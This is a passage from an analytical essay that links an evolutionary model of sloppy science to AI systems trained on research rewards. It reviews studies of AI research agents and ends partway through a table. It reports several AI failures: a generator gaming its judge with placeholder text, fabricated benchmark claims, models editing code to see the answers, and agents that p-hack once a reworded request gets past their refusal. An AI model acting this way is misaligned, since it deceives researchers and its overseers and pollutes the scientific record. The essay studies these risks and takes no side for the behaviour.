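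The reward model put 48.0% of unseen papers in exactly the right category and 90.6% within one category of it. GPT-5, without special training, got 27.7% exactly right, and guessing would get about 20%. Some of the reward model's accuracy comes from the goal alone. A simple statistical method that counts words reached 34% from the text of the goal and 36% from the text of the idea. The goal can't help rank the four competing ideas in step 3, because they all share it. The 48% comes from papers that each had their own goal, so it doesn't measure how well the reward model ranks ideas for the same goal.

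In the final test, three versions of GPT judged whether each generated idea was impactful compared with the idea in the real paper. The table shows what share of the 7,472 ideas passed.

| Evaluator | Untrained generator | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33% | 27% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53% | 60% | 82% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3% | 5% | 20% |
| Majority of the three | 31% | 27% | 52% |

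All three evaluators rated the fully trained generator highest, so the training changed something they respond to. But they disagree so much about how many ideas are impactful that the percentages mean little on their own.

Part of the change may be that the trained generator's ideas include made-up results, as one example from Kale and colleagues suggests. The goal was to detect fake faces shown to a camera. The trained generator's idea included a detailed architecture with named components and a claim that the method reaches state-of-the-art results on two benchmark datasets with far fewer labelled examples than usual. The evaluators judged the idea impactful, though nobody had built or run the system. The untrained generator's idea was vaguer but included no such claim.

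### Scores that don't come from citations

In *Debate as Reward*, AI judges score an idea before anyone tests it, so the reward is a form of judged promise, but the standard is a published paper. *Debate as Reward* takes papers that two machine-learning conferences accepted, keeps roughly the better-reviewed half, and extracts the research question from each. The generator sees only the question. Two judges, who also see the paper, debate whether the generator's idea matches the paper's core method, and a third then awards 1 or 0. A sound idea that differs from the published one therefore earns nothing.

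The generator learned to exploit earlier versions of the judge. In one case, it wrote a placeholder such as "... the answer part ..." instead of an idea. The judge, which had access to the real paper, filled in the missing idea itself, found that it matched the paper, and gave a score of 1. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score through a flaw in the scoring rather than by doing the task.

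The team tried more than fifty versions of the judge's instructions and checked them against 177 examples labelled by seven experts. With a single judge, 85% of the rewarded ideas deserved the reward, and with the final panel of three judges, all of them did. But the panel rewarded only 30% of the deserving ideas, compared with 49% for the single judge. In the terms of the 2016 model, the panel has a very low false-positive rate and low power.

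The panel's perfect record is limited evidence of its reliability. The reported figures imply that the panel rewarded only about 17 of the 177 examples in each run, and 17 correct decisions in a row are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 16%. The examples also came from earlier training runs, so they can't include tricks that a generator would discover only by training against the final panel.

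Human experts rated ideas for 30 open research questions from PhD students on a scale from 1 to 5. They scored the trained generator's ideas higher than the untrained model's for novelty (3.43 against 2.83) and effectiveness (3.38 against 2.93), but slightly lower for feasibility (3.13 against 3.29). The trained generator wrote ten ideas per question and submitted the one it selected as the most novel, which may explain part of its lead.

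The AI Scientist is an AI research agent that uses scores without training on them. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a system that takes a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper. It steers existing language models with written instructions. After each stage of experiments, a language model picks the most promising version, and the next stage builds on that version's code. A separate automated reviewer scores the finished papers, and the researchers used these scores to compare versions of the system.

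The automated reviewer is about as accurate as a human one, but it makes different mistakes. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted papers and on rejected papers) was 66% on 2025 papers, the same as human reviewers had in an earlier experiment. But it accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for the humans. An AI trained with this reviewer's decisions as its reward would be rewarded for about half of the papers that the conference would have rejected.

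Lu and colleagues also sent three of the system's papers to human reviewers at a conference workshop that accepted 70% of submissions. They chose the three from a larger number of outputs but did not edit them. One scored above the average acceptance threshold, and the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it if the team had not agreed beforehand to withdraw it. That paper reported a negative result, which the workshop had asked for, but a venue that publishes only positive results would have rejected it.

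When the AI Scientist selects among experiments, there is a form of inheritance, because the winning code passes to the next stage. If the system then reports the winner's results on the same data it used to choose it, this works much like p-hacking. But the inheritance ends with the project. However well a paper does, the language model starts the next one with the same tendencies, unless training on the outcome has changed them.

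### How the parts correspond

A lab in the 2016 model has one set of methods. A language model can respond to the same request in many ways, each with some probability. The model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that make it up, determine these probabilities. The population of labs therefore corresponds to the range of responses that one model might give.

| In the 2016 model | In training on rewards |
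|---|---|
| A lab's methods | A tendency of the model, such as proposing safe ideas or claiming untested results |
| The share of labs with those methods | The probability that the model acts on that tendency |
| A published paper | A high reward |
| A new lab inherits its parent's methods | An update to the weights makes high-scoring responses more likely |
| A lab closes | Low-scoring responses become less likely |
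| Random mutation | The model gives different responses to the same request |

The three projects that train a generator use versions of group relative policy optimisation. The model writes several responses to a request, and the update then makes those that scored above the group's average more probable and the others less probable. As with labs, success depends on how a response compares with its competitors, so a mediocre idea becomes more probable if the others in its group are worse.

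### The replicator equation

Biologists describe selection among competing types with the *replicator equation*. In its simplest form, a type's share of the population in the next round is

new share = old share × (the type's reward / the average reward)

A type's share doubles if it earns twice the average reward and halves if it earns half the average. The average rises as types with higher rewards spread, so a type's growth slows once it has nearly taken over.

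Suppose an AI research agent usually works carefully but uses a sloppier method in 1% of its projects, and the sloppy method earns 2.55 times as much reward. In the 2016 model, a lab with an effort of 15 has the same advantage in published papers over a lab with an effort of 75. The last column of the table uses those labs' error rates.

| Round | Share of projects using the sloppy method | Share of positive results that are false |
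|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 37% |
| 3 | 14% | 46% |
| 5 | 52% | 60% |
| 7 | 88% | 67% |
| 10 | 99% | 69% |

The agent uses the sloppy method in most projects after five rounds and in almost all of them after ten. Its odds against the careful method grow by a factor of 2.55 each round, from 1 to 99 at the start to about 117 to 1 at the end. Someone who checked the agent's work after the first round would find the sloppy method in only 2.5% of projects.

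Training follows a close relative of this rule. Developers usually want a model to earn more reward without becoming too different from the model they started with, so they subtract a penalty for the distance between the two. (The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to each response.) The strength of the penalty is a number called β. If training goes on until it can't improve the total any further, the result is

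new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The formula uses the symbol ∝, meaning "in proportion to", because the probabilities must be rescaled to add up to 1. In the replicator equation above, a type's share grows in proportion to its reward. Here it grows in proportion to the exponential of its reward, so one type's advantage over another depends on the difference between their rewards, not their ratio. A difference of 0.94β multiplies the odds by 2.55, as in the example.

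The connection is even closer when selection runs continuously instead of in rounds. Under the replicator equation, a type's share grows at a rate equal to its reward minus the average reward. After a time t, each share is proportional to its starting value times exp(reward × t), which is the training formula with t in place of 1/β. Weakening the penalty therefore has the same effect as letting selection run longer.

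Real training only approximates the formula. It samples responses, updates the model in small steps, and usually stops long before the end point. In the simplest training methods, a tendency that the model almost never shows also spreads more slowly at first than the replicator equation implies, because the update can reinforce only responses that the model has given. The five rounds in the example illustrate how a steady advantage compounds, and a round doesn't correspond to any fixed number of training steps.

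### Where training differs from a scientific career

The most obvious difference is speed. Lab methods in the 2016 model change over many careers, whereas a training run takes hours or days. If a reward favours sloppy work, a generator can go wrong before anyone has checked any of its ideas in the real world. But developers can find the problem quickly, go back to the earlier version and train again, which a scientific field cannot do.

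Luck also matters less in training a generator. In the 2016 model, chance outweighs small differences in effort between careful labs. A generator's update averages over thousands of requests, so small advantages can add up. The training method may even enlarge them. Tong and colleagues and Kale and colleagues both divide the rewards within each group by how much those rewards vary. If three ideas tie, the fourth gets the same push whether it scores one category higher or two. Weak selection protects careful labs for a long time in the simulation, but a generator would have much less of that protection.

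Variation also works differently. Mutations in the 2016 model are rare, small and random. A language model has learned from a vast number of papers, good and bad, so it can already imitate most of the ways people do research. Its responses to one request can vary widely, and each update shifts the next batch towards whatever scored well. Stewart and Plotkin's hopeful result depends on labs changing their methods in small steps, so it may not hold for a generator or research agent that sometimes tries something drastically different and could jump straight to minimal effort. The same flexibility would help it find a better method if the reward favoured one.

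All copies of a model share the same weights and therefore the same mistakes. Human labs are diverse, and a careful lab can repeat a careless lab's study. If one model proposes the ideas, runs the tests and repeats them, the repetitions may fail in the same way, so several positive results in a row are weaker evidence than they would be from independent labs. What a model learns in one subject can also affect its work in others. When Tong and colleagues trained a small judge only on computer science papers, its accuracy rose from 52% to 61% in physics and from 71% to 78% in mathematics. That was a useful skill, but there is no reason to expect bad habits to stay in one field either. The advantage of shared weights is that one correction reaches every copy, whereas reformers of human science have to persuade each lab.

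The simulated labs have no equivalent of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so they can drift as far as selection takes them. The penalty could be a strong protection, but its strength depends on β. The table applies the formula to a tendency that starts at 1% and earns a reward 0.1 higher than the alternatives, which in Tong and colleagues' system would mean winning 10 percentage points more comparisons.

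| β | How much the odds grow | Final share of the tendency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 times | 2.7% |
| 0.03 | 28 times | 22% |
| 0.01 | 22,000 times | 99.6% |
| 0.001 | more than a trillion times | about 100% |

Tong and colleagues set β to 0.001, Kale and colleagues set it to 0.01, and *Debate as Reward* set it to 0, which removes the penalty. At these values the penalty would hardly restrain a generator that trained to the end point, and rescaling the rewards usually makes the gaps larger than 0.1. The two citation-trained generators went through their training requests only once, so stopping early probably did more than the penalty to keep them close to their starting point.

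Careless labs get part of their advantage from starting more studies per year. Both citation-trained generators are rewarded for each idea separately, so they gain nothing by producing more. In the example, the sloppy method would then earn 2.08 times as much instead of 2.55, because its studies are about twice as likely to give a positive result. It would still take over, but more slowly, reaching a majority in seven rounds instead of five and 99% in 13 instead of ten. A developer who gave an agent a fixed amount of computing time and rewarded everything it published in that time would restore the full advantage.

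A lab in the model gets credit for published papers, whereas the citation-trained generators get credit for predicted citations. The predictor is trained only on text, so a description can earn the reward by resembling highly cited work, even if the idea wouldn't work. Human careers don't have this source of error, since a lab at least has to write a paper that an editor accepts. Kale and colleagues warn that people could use such systems to produce ideas aimed at attention or citations instead of reproducible work, and the equations suggest that this can happen without anyone intending it.

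Finally, a developer can change the reward at any time, whereas no one is in charge of what science rewards. Journals, universities and funders each control a part of it, and a university that stops counting papers may lose out to others that still do. *Debate as Reward* describes rewriting its judge dozens of times, each time the generator found a way round it. But the researchers first had to notice each trick by reading the outputs. A placeholder is easy to spot, but it would be much harder to notice that a generator had begun to favour ideas that tend to produce positive results for the wrong reasons.

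## What do the models predict for a generator rewarded for positive results?

The prediction depends on what the generator controls. If it only chooses hypotheses, and other people test all of them equally well, a reward for positive results should make its ideas true more often, but also safer. If it can choose questions where the usual test gives misleading results, or if it runs the tests itself, the same reward can make most of its positive results false.

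All of this follows from the formula for the chance that a study gives a positive result:

P = bW + (1 − b)α

Labs in the 2016 model could change only W (power) and α (the false-positive rate), but a generator can also change b, the share of its hypotheses that are true. The calculations below use assumed values to show which way the reward pushes, and they are not estimates for any real system.

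### When the generator only chooses hypotheses

Suppose a generator proposes hypotheses, and independent labs test each one with a power of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. The generator earns a point for each positive result. Because it has no influence on the tests, it can earn more only by proposing hypotheses that are more likely to be true.

| Share of hypotheses that are true | Chance of a positive result | Share of positive results that are true | Expected information per study |
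|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.125 | 64% | 0.21 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.425 | 94% | 0.48 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.725 | 99% | 0.17 bits |

In this case, the reward works roughly as its supporters hope. Some false hypotheses still earn a point by chance, but every kind is equally likely to, so the generator can't learn to gain more reward by favoring one kind of false hypothesis over another.

The generator also has to predict which ideas will work, and there is some evidence that language models can learn to do this in engineering. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of machine-learning ideas with known benchmark results and trained a small model to predict which idea in a pair did better. It was right 77% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-5.

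The last column of the table shows the weakness of the reward. It gives the expected reduction in uncertainty about a hypothesis, in bits, where a study that settled an even-odds question beyond doubt would provide one bit. A hypothesis that is 90% likely to be true receives almost six times as much reward as one that is 10% likely, but testing it teaches us less. The easiest way to get positive results is to propose what everybody already believes. Large, obvious effects are also rewarded more than subtle ones, because studies detect them more reliably.

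*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* describes a similar narrowing in a generator rewarded for the results of experiments on machine-learning code. The average result improved but the best result did not, because the generator settled on a few simple ideas that were easy to implement. Easy ideas are not the same as obvious truths, but the cause is probably related, since training that maximises the average favours dependable, modest gains over rare large ones.

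### When some questions fool the test

Few fields have a test that works equally well on every question. Suppose labs look for causes of lung cancer by searching health records for associations. People who carry cigarette lighters get lung cancer more often, because many of them smoke. Smoking is a *confounder*, a common cause that links two things when neither causes the other. A study testing whether lighters cause cancer would give a positive result nearly every time, even if the researchers made no statistical mistakes.

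If one hypothesis in ten is true in a class of such questions and α is 0.6, the chance of a positive result is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.62, and only 13% of the positive results are true. In a well-chosen class, where half the hypotheses are true and α is 0.05, the chance is only 0.425, although 94% of the positive results are true. A generator rewarded for positive results therefore earns almost one and a half times as much from the confounded class. It also earns more from that class than from any soundly tested class in which fewer than 76% of the hypotheses are true.

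The generator doesn't need to have learned what confounding is. The next table applies the replicator equation from the previous section to a generator that starts with 98% ordinary hypotheses (one in ten true, α of 0.05), 1% well-chosen ones and 1% confounded ones.

| Round | Ordinary | Well-chosen | Confounded | Studies with a positive result | Positive results that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
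| 0 | 98% | 1% | 1% | 13% | 63% |
| 2 | 73% | 9% | 18% | 24% | 45% |
| 3 | 38% | 15% | 47% | 40% | 32% |
| 5 | 3% | 13% | 84% | 58% | 21% |
| 10 | 0% | 2% | 98% | 62% | 14% |

A developer who watched only the reward would see steady improvement. True findings also rise at first, from about 8 per 100 studies to 13 in round three, because well-chosen hypotheses spread early on too, but they then fall back to 9. If the generator could also find plenty of hypotheses that are 90% likely to be true, these would eventually displace the confounded ones, because they earn 0.725. So training could lead to obvious truths or to false findings, depending on which kind of positive result is easier to get.

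Repeating the same test wouldn't reveal a confounder that affects both studies. In that case, a successful replication lowers the chance that the hypothesis is true from 13% to 11%, because real effects sometimes fail a retest but false positives caused by the confounder don't. Researchers need a different method, such as a randomised experiment, to expose the confounder.

### When the agent runs the test itself

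An AI research agent that designs and analyses its own studies controls W and α as well as b, so the 2016 model applies to it directly. The agent may be able to go further than human labs, which could not confirm every hypothesis they tested without making colleagues suspicious. An automatic reward includes no such check, so nothing in it stops an agent from confirming every hypothesis unless developers inspect the work.

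The simplest way to get positive results is to choose a lenient test. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) discusses AI systems that reconstruct what a person is looking at from brain scans. The image generators in these systems make realistic pictures even if the scan contributes almost nothing. Kamitani and Shirakawa suppose that 95% of genuine reconstructions and 90% of spurious ones look realistic. They compare this with a harder test, in which the reconstruction must identify the true image among 100 candidates, and assume that 90% of genuine reconstructions and 1% of spurious ones pass.

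If one reconstruction in ten is genuine, the formula gives a 0.905 chance of passing the realism test and a 0.099 chance of passing the harder identification test. An agent that could pick its own test would earn nine times as much reward from the realism test, even though passing it is nearly worthless as evidence. Only 10% of the reconstructions that passed it would be genuine, compared with 91% for the identification test.

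An agent can also keep a respectable test and run it repeatedly. If each analysis of a false hypothesis has a 5% chance of a positive result, the chance that at least one of m independent analyses is positive is

1 − (1 − 0.05)<sup>m</sup>

*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) points out that the chance of at least one false positive passes 64% at 20 analyses and 99% at 100. The table shows how the reward changes when the agent reports any positive result it finds, assuming a base rate of 0.1 and a power of 0.8 for each analysis.

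| Independent analyses | False hypotheses that pass | Chance of a positive result | Positive results that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.125 | 64% |
| 5 | 23% | 0.30 | 33% |
| 20 | 64% | 0.68 | 15% |
| 100 | 99% | 0.99 | 10% |

With 20 analyses, the false-positive rate is almost as high as the 67% that labs with minimum effort reach in the 2016 model. With 100 analyses, only one positive result in ten is true, the same share as among the hypotheses before testing. Kamitani and Shirakawa conclude more generally that once false claims look as convincing as true ones, the share of published findings that are true falls to the base rate.

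Analyses of a single dataset overlap, so the false-positive rate would rise more slowly than the table shows. Attempts are closer to independent when an agent can run a fresh simulation or retrain a model for each one. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) argues that AI systems can go through many candidate results quickly and select the most favourable, which makes this kind of bias a bigger risk than in human research.

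### Why cheap computation does not remove the pressure

In the 2016 model, careless labs publish more than careful ones partly because they work faster. Without that speed advantage, a lab with minimum effort still publishes 5.4 times as much as a careful one, because it gets more positive results. This suggests that automation would not remove the incentive to cut corners, even though careful work takes an AI agent little extra time.

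Abundant computation also lets an agent test the same hypothesis repeatedly. Suppose an agent has 20 times as much data as a normal study needs. If it pools the data into one large study, it will detect almost every true effect. With the usual 5% threshold and a base rate of 0.1, its chance of a positive result is 0.145, and 69% of its positive results are true. If it instead runs 20 separate studies of the hypothesis and reports any that succeed, its chance of a positive result is 0.68, but only 15% of its positive results are true. The second plan earns 4.7 times the reward from the same amount of data. The agent could use the extra data to set a stricter threshold, but that would lower its reward if it is rewarded for positive results.

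Real outcomes can also be too expensive to use as a reward. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted to train a model to propose better ways of building language models. They estimated that testing every proposal from a typical training run would take 25,600 experiments and cost over $16 million. So they used a second language model to predict how much a proposal would help, based on records of past experiments.

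A predictor like this is another test whose errors a generator can exploit. Training increasingly favours proposals that the predictor overrates, which tend to be unlike the experiments in its records. When Lin and colleagues kept the records fixed, the predictor eventually ranked proposals worse than chance. They largely prevented this by periodically running the proposed experiments that the predictor rated highest and adding the results to its records.

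If the reward is publication, making papers easier to produce can also weaken peer review. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models authors who choose between exploratory research and research designed for acceptance, and reviewers who choose between careful assessment and relying on superficial signals of quality. Both groups gradually shift towards whichever option rewards them more.

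A made-up example shows how the effort of producing a paper affects which kind an author chooses to write. Suppose an accepted paper is worth 1 to its author, and effort is measured in the same units. Careful reviewers accept acceptance-oriented papers 10 percentage points less often than exploratory ones, and superficial reviewers accept them 30 points more often. If both kinds take equal effort, acceptance-oriented papers have a higher expected return when more than a quarter of reviews are superficial. If AI reduces the effort they take by 0.05, that threshold falls to an eighth. If AI reduces it by more than 0.1, they have a higher expected return even when every reviewer is careful.

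More submissions then mean more work for reviewers, which makes superficial reviewing more tempting and so favours acceptance-oriented papers. Under some conditions, Liu and colleagues' model has two stable states, one with exploratory work and careful reviews and the other with neither. They used illustrative numbers and describe the result as a warning, not a forecast. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) contains another model of the same trade-off. In that model, AI raises output but also suppresses more negative results, and a mix of human and AI work beats full automation.

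### What publication and citations add to the reward

A reward for positive results depends only on the test, but a publication reward also depends on editors and reviewers, who can reject a sound study because it is dull or accept a weak one because it is well written. *AlphaResearch* (2025) describes a system that uses this kind of signal to filter generated ideas before any experiment is run. Its reward model was trained on peer reviews from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and to pass, ideas had to score above the midpoint between the conference's accepting and rejecting scores.

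Since journals rarely want to publish the obvious, a publication reward should discourage the safe hypotheses that a plain reward for positive results encourages. But it also rewards surprise, which Smaldino and McElreath expected to favour false results. How much harm this does depends on the tests. The next table again assumes a power of 0.8, but the reward for a positive result is now 1 − b, so it is larger when the hypothesis was less likely beforehand.

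| Chance that the hypothesis is true | Expected reward with sound tests (α = 0.05) | Expected reward with confounded tests (α = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

With sound tests, this reward is highest for hypotheses that are about as likely to be true as false, which are also the most informative to test. The plain reward is worse because it is highest for near-certainties. With confounded tests, this reward keeps growing as hypotheses become less plausible, so the generator does best by proposing claims that are certainly false.

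A steeper premium on unlikely hypotheses can favor false positives even when the tests are sound. If a positive result were worth 1/b, where b is the hypothesis's chance of being true before testing, hypotheses with a 1% chance would earn 4.6 times as much on average as those with a 10% chance, but only 14% of their positive results would be true.

*AutoDiscovery* (2025) explicitly rewards surprise. Its system asks a language model how likely a hypothesis is, shows it the evidence and asks again. A result counts as surprising if the model's average belief crosses a threshold, normally 50%. Evidence against a hypothesis the model had rated likely also counts, so the reward has the advantage of not favouring positive results. But a misleading test can shift the model's belief as easily as a sound one.

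*Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) found that a system whose starting beliefs never change counts variations on an earlier discovery as new surprises and keeps searching areas it has already exhausted. Its remedy is to update the beliefs after each discovery.

Citations are in principle the most informative of the three signals, because later researchers have time to find out whether a result is useful. The evidence that psychology articles with stronger results now attract somewhat more citations is consistent with this. But citations also reward popular topics, and Smaldino and McElreath note that scholars often cite thoroughly discredited work because they don't know it has been discredited.

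The two generators described earlier are rewarded for *predicted* citations, which lose much of this advantage because the prediction comes before anyone has tested the idea. Kale and colleagues call citations a delayed and noisy signal and suggest that future work could use other outcomes, including reproducibility.

### When does the prediction fail?

The prediction that false findings will spread depends on α being high somewhere the generator can reach. If no false claim can pass the test, the formula becomes P = bW, and the generator can earn more only by proposing claims that are true and that the test can detect. Kamitani and Shirakawa name three kinds of check that come close to excluding false claims: software that verifies mathematical proofs, predictions of data nobody has seen, and physical experiments with success criteria fixed in advance.

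Mathematics is the clearest case, because a proof checker rejects an invalid argument however persuasive it looks. But the checker verifies only the formal statement it is given. If the generator also translates the problem into formal language, it can earn the reward by proving an easier statement than the one people care about.

Engineering is a strong case too, as long as the generator can't alter the measurement. Lin and colleagues tested their trained model by running its proposals on tasks it hadn't seen. For ordinary language models, which predict text one piece at a time, the proposals improved the score by an average of 17 thousandths of a bit per byte, compared with 6.5 for GPT-6-sol, a much stronger model to start with. Before training, the same model's proposals made the score worse by 8. Training on outcomes can clearly work, although 39% of the trained model's proposals still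 made results worse.

The protection can be fragile, however. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, models were supposed to improve a program that predicts the next piece of text. Several times during development, they changed the program in a way that let it see the text it was meant to predict. The researchers then fixed the evaluation settings and used a separate procedure that reveals one piece of text at a time. They had an objective measure from the beginning, but it became trustworthy only after these changes.

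A test that can't be fooled may still miss important truths. The essay *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) points out that the best evidence for a deep theory may take centuries to arrive. When Copernicus proposed in 1543 that the Earth goes round the Sun, his model predicted the positions of the planets less accurately than the old one. His theory also implied that nearby stars should appear to shift as the Earth moves, a shift astronomers first measured in 1838.

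In the formula's terms, such a theory has very low power within any practical training period. If half of a class of bold theories are true but only one in ten of the true ones passes within that period, the chance of a positive result is 0.075. Ordinary hypotheses have a higher chance, 0.125, although only a tenth of them are true. The generator would learn to avoid bold theories, even though false hypotheses are rewarded no more than 5% of the time.

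Penalties for later failure could also keep the reward honest. Suppose labs retest a share r of the generator's positive results with a sound method (power 0.8, α of 0.05), and the generator loses c points for each one that fails. The expected rewards for the two classes in the earlier example become

confounded class: 0.62 − 0.53rc

well-chosen class: 0.425 − 0.10rc

The well-chosen class earns more once rc, the share of positive results retested times the penalty, exceeds 0.46. Labs would have to retest more than 46% of positive results if the penalty were one point, and more than 4.6% if it were ten.

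This is much more hopeful than the 2016 model, where even a penalty of 100 points did not preserve careful methods. Careless labs in that model could still spread their methods if they escaped punishment, but a generator's bad ideas are much less likely to survive by luck.

The retest has to use a different method, though. If the same confounder makes every false finding pass the retest, the confounded class loses only 0.016rc, because only its true findings ever fail. The penalty then widens the gap in favour of false findings. Retests also take time, and a generator may train on thousands of ideas before the first penalty arrives.

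### How could researchers test these predictions?

The most direct experiment needs a setting where researchers know the right answers, such as the complete tables of machine-learning results that Yang and Shi used to check hypotheses. They could add a class of questions on which the standard test often gives false positives, then train copies of the same generator on the results of that test. Suppose the generator can choose between well-chosen questions, where half the hypotheses are true, and misleading ones, where a tenth are. The formula predicts that it should move to the misleading questions only when their false-positive rate exceeds about 38%. A real generator might not switch at exactly this point, but if it stayed with the well-chosen questions even when the false-positive rate on the misleading ones was 60% or more, that would count strongly against the argument about questions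 that produce false positives.

Researchers could test whether training has made an agent's own methods less careful by giving it datasets with the labels shuffled, for example by randomly reassigning which patients received a drug. Shuffling removes any real effect, so every positive result is false. The researchers would run the agent's whole routine, including its choice of which analysis to report, before and after training. If training raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 20%, testing each version on about 75 shuffled datasets would give an 80% chance of detecting the increase. If the rate stayed at 5% after long training that rewarded positive results, the lab model would be a poor guide to that agent.

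Testing the prediction about safe ideas requires estimating how likely each hypothesis is to be true before it is tested. If training works as the formula suggests, the average estimate should rise towards certainty and the ideas should become less varied. Researchers could then train further copies of the generator on predicted publication and predicted citations. A mild premium on surprise should bring the estimates back towards even odds if the tests are sound, but push them towards zero if the tests are misleading.

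## What have tests of AI research agents found?

The prediction that outcome rewards will spread careless methods depends on AI research agents already using such methods some of the time. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that they do. Agents reached different conclusions from the same data, and many reported a favourable fluke when a user asked for something compelling.

Some of the experiments test selection within a project, where an agent tries several analyses and reports the one with the best result. None of them trained an agent on outcomes, so they don't show whether rewarding outcomes would make this practice more common in later projects.

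### How much do conclusions vary between runs?

Selection needs variation to act on, and AI agents can choose different methods even when given the same task. According to a blog post by Ciprian, *150 Claude Code Agents Got the Same Data. They Produced Different Results*, Gao and Xiao gave 150 copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, identical data, hypotheses and instructions. The results differed substantially because the agents chose different but reasonable methods. An earlier study of 164 human research teams found the same thing.

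Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) did a larger version with 4,946 runs, reported in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. They used four models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models) and three questions, such as whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. They told each agent which quantity to estimate, so that differences in results couldn't come from answering different questions. An AI auditor read the record of each run and rejected a third of them for faults such as invented results. The remaining 3,303 runs still gave different answers. Some estimated that people who watch more television news have policy views more closely tied to their ideology, and others estimated the opposite. Much of the spread came from ordinary decisions, such as which control variables to include and which election years to combine.

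Variation can also enter before the analysis starts. Social scientists increasingly use language models to label texts, for example by political ideology, and then analyse the labels statistically. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models and several wordings of the instructions, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect, at least one combination of model and wording produced a statistically significant effect. Some combinations could also hide 98.1% of the true effects, and turn 68.3% of them into significant effects in the wrong direction.

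The 94.4% is what somebody could achieve by trying every combination and keeping the best. A researcher who picks one combination in good faith would reach a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time with the best models and 50% with the smallest. Most of these errors missed a real effect instead of inventing one, so the labels by themselves don't lean towards positive results. Their errors become a reliable source of false findings only when somebody searches for them. Baumann and colleagues measured how often such a search could succeed but did not study anyone carrying one out.

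### Does asking for a result change what agents report?

In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?*, a working paper from February 2026, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues tested how Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex respond to pressure. According to the summary in *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), the agents analysed four published political science datasets in which the original researchers had found little or no effect, under two framings of the research and four levels of pressure to find something. When asked outright for significant results, the agents refused and called it scientific misconduct.

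A differently worded request got past the refusals, and the agents then searched systematically through statistical models for larger effects. The estimates grew most in studies whose design left the analyst many choices. Without explicit pressure, the agents behaved much better. Under standard or merely directional instructions, Asher's group and Bertran's group found shifts that Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) describe as modest in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*.

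This is reassuring about everyday use, but less so about training. To refuse, an agent must recognise that somebody has asked for something improper. An agent rewarded for positive results during training would receive ordinary research tasks, with nothing to refuse, and each update would reinforce whatever it had done when the result came out positive.

Bertran and colleagues also varied the agents' instructions. They told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and some that it was plausible, and encouraged others to look for supporting analyses, in the strongest version by p-hacking. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher under the strongest encouragement than under the most sceptical instructions, by 34 percentage points on the television question and by 66 on whether AI assistance slows programmers down. Simply calling the hypothesis plausible made little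 difference. The auditor rejected 57% of runs under the strongest encouragement and 23% under neutral instructions, which narrowed the gap between the groups but did not close it.

Miao and colleagues found that a stated opinion alone could shift AI agents' results. They gave agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 a short paragraph of opinion, such as a view for or against immigration, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Twenty agents per opinion worked on each of four questions. On whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, the gap between the two camps was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap remained after Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures to remove any real relationship.

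That effect may not hold for newer models. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) repeated the immigration experiment and found nearly the same result with Sonnet 4.6. Thirteen of 18 anti-immigration agents reported a significant negative effect, and nine of 19 pro-immigration agents reported a significant positive one. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its assigned opinion. Claims about how AI agents behave should therefore name the model.

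An agent can run the right statistics and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. The blog post *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026) summarises two such experiments. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), wording that invited confirmation raised the share of verdicts in favour of a hypothesis from 10% to 90%. The agents changed only which results they reported, not their analyses.

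The other experiment had Codex judge whether published findings could be reproduced. A confirmatory prompt raised the share of reproducible findings it recognised from 62% to 74%, but lowered the share of irreproducible ones it recognised from 90% to 60%. In the terms of the 2016 model, power rose a little and the false-positive rate rose from 10% to 40%, the same change a lab would show if its effort fell from about 14 to about 3. These figures are second-hand, but they fit the pattern in the other studies.

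### Do agents pick analyses because the results look good?

Gunsilius and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of selection within a project. They simulated 100 datasets from a 2,000-person trial of an employment programme that had no effect. Each dataset contained nine outcomes, such as earnings and psychological distress, measured six and twelve months later. They asked the agent for "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study, and told it to explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was.

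The table shows how often each model reported a significant effect. An analyst who fixed one analysis in advance would report one 5% of the time. The last column gives the number of independent analyses, m, that someone would have to try to reach the same rate by luck, calculated with the previous section's formula, 1 − (1 − 0.05)<sup>m</sup>.

| Model | Reports a significant effect | Equivalent number of independent analyses |
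|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 15 |
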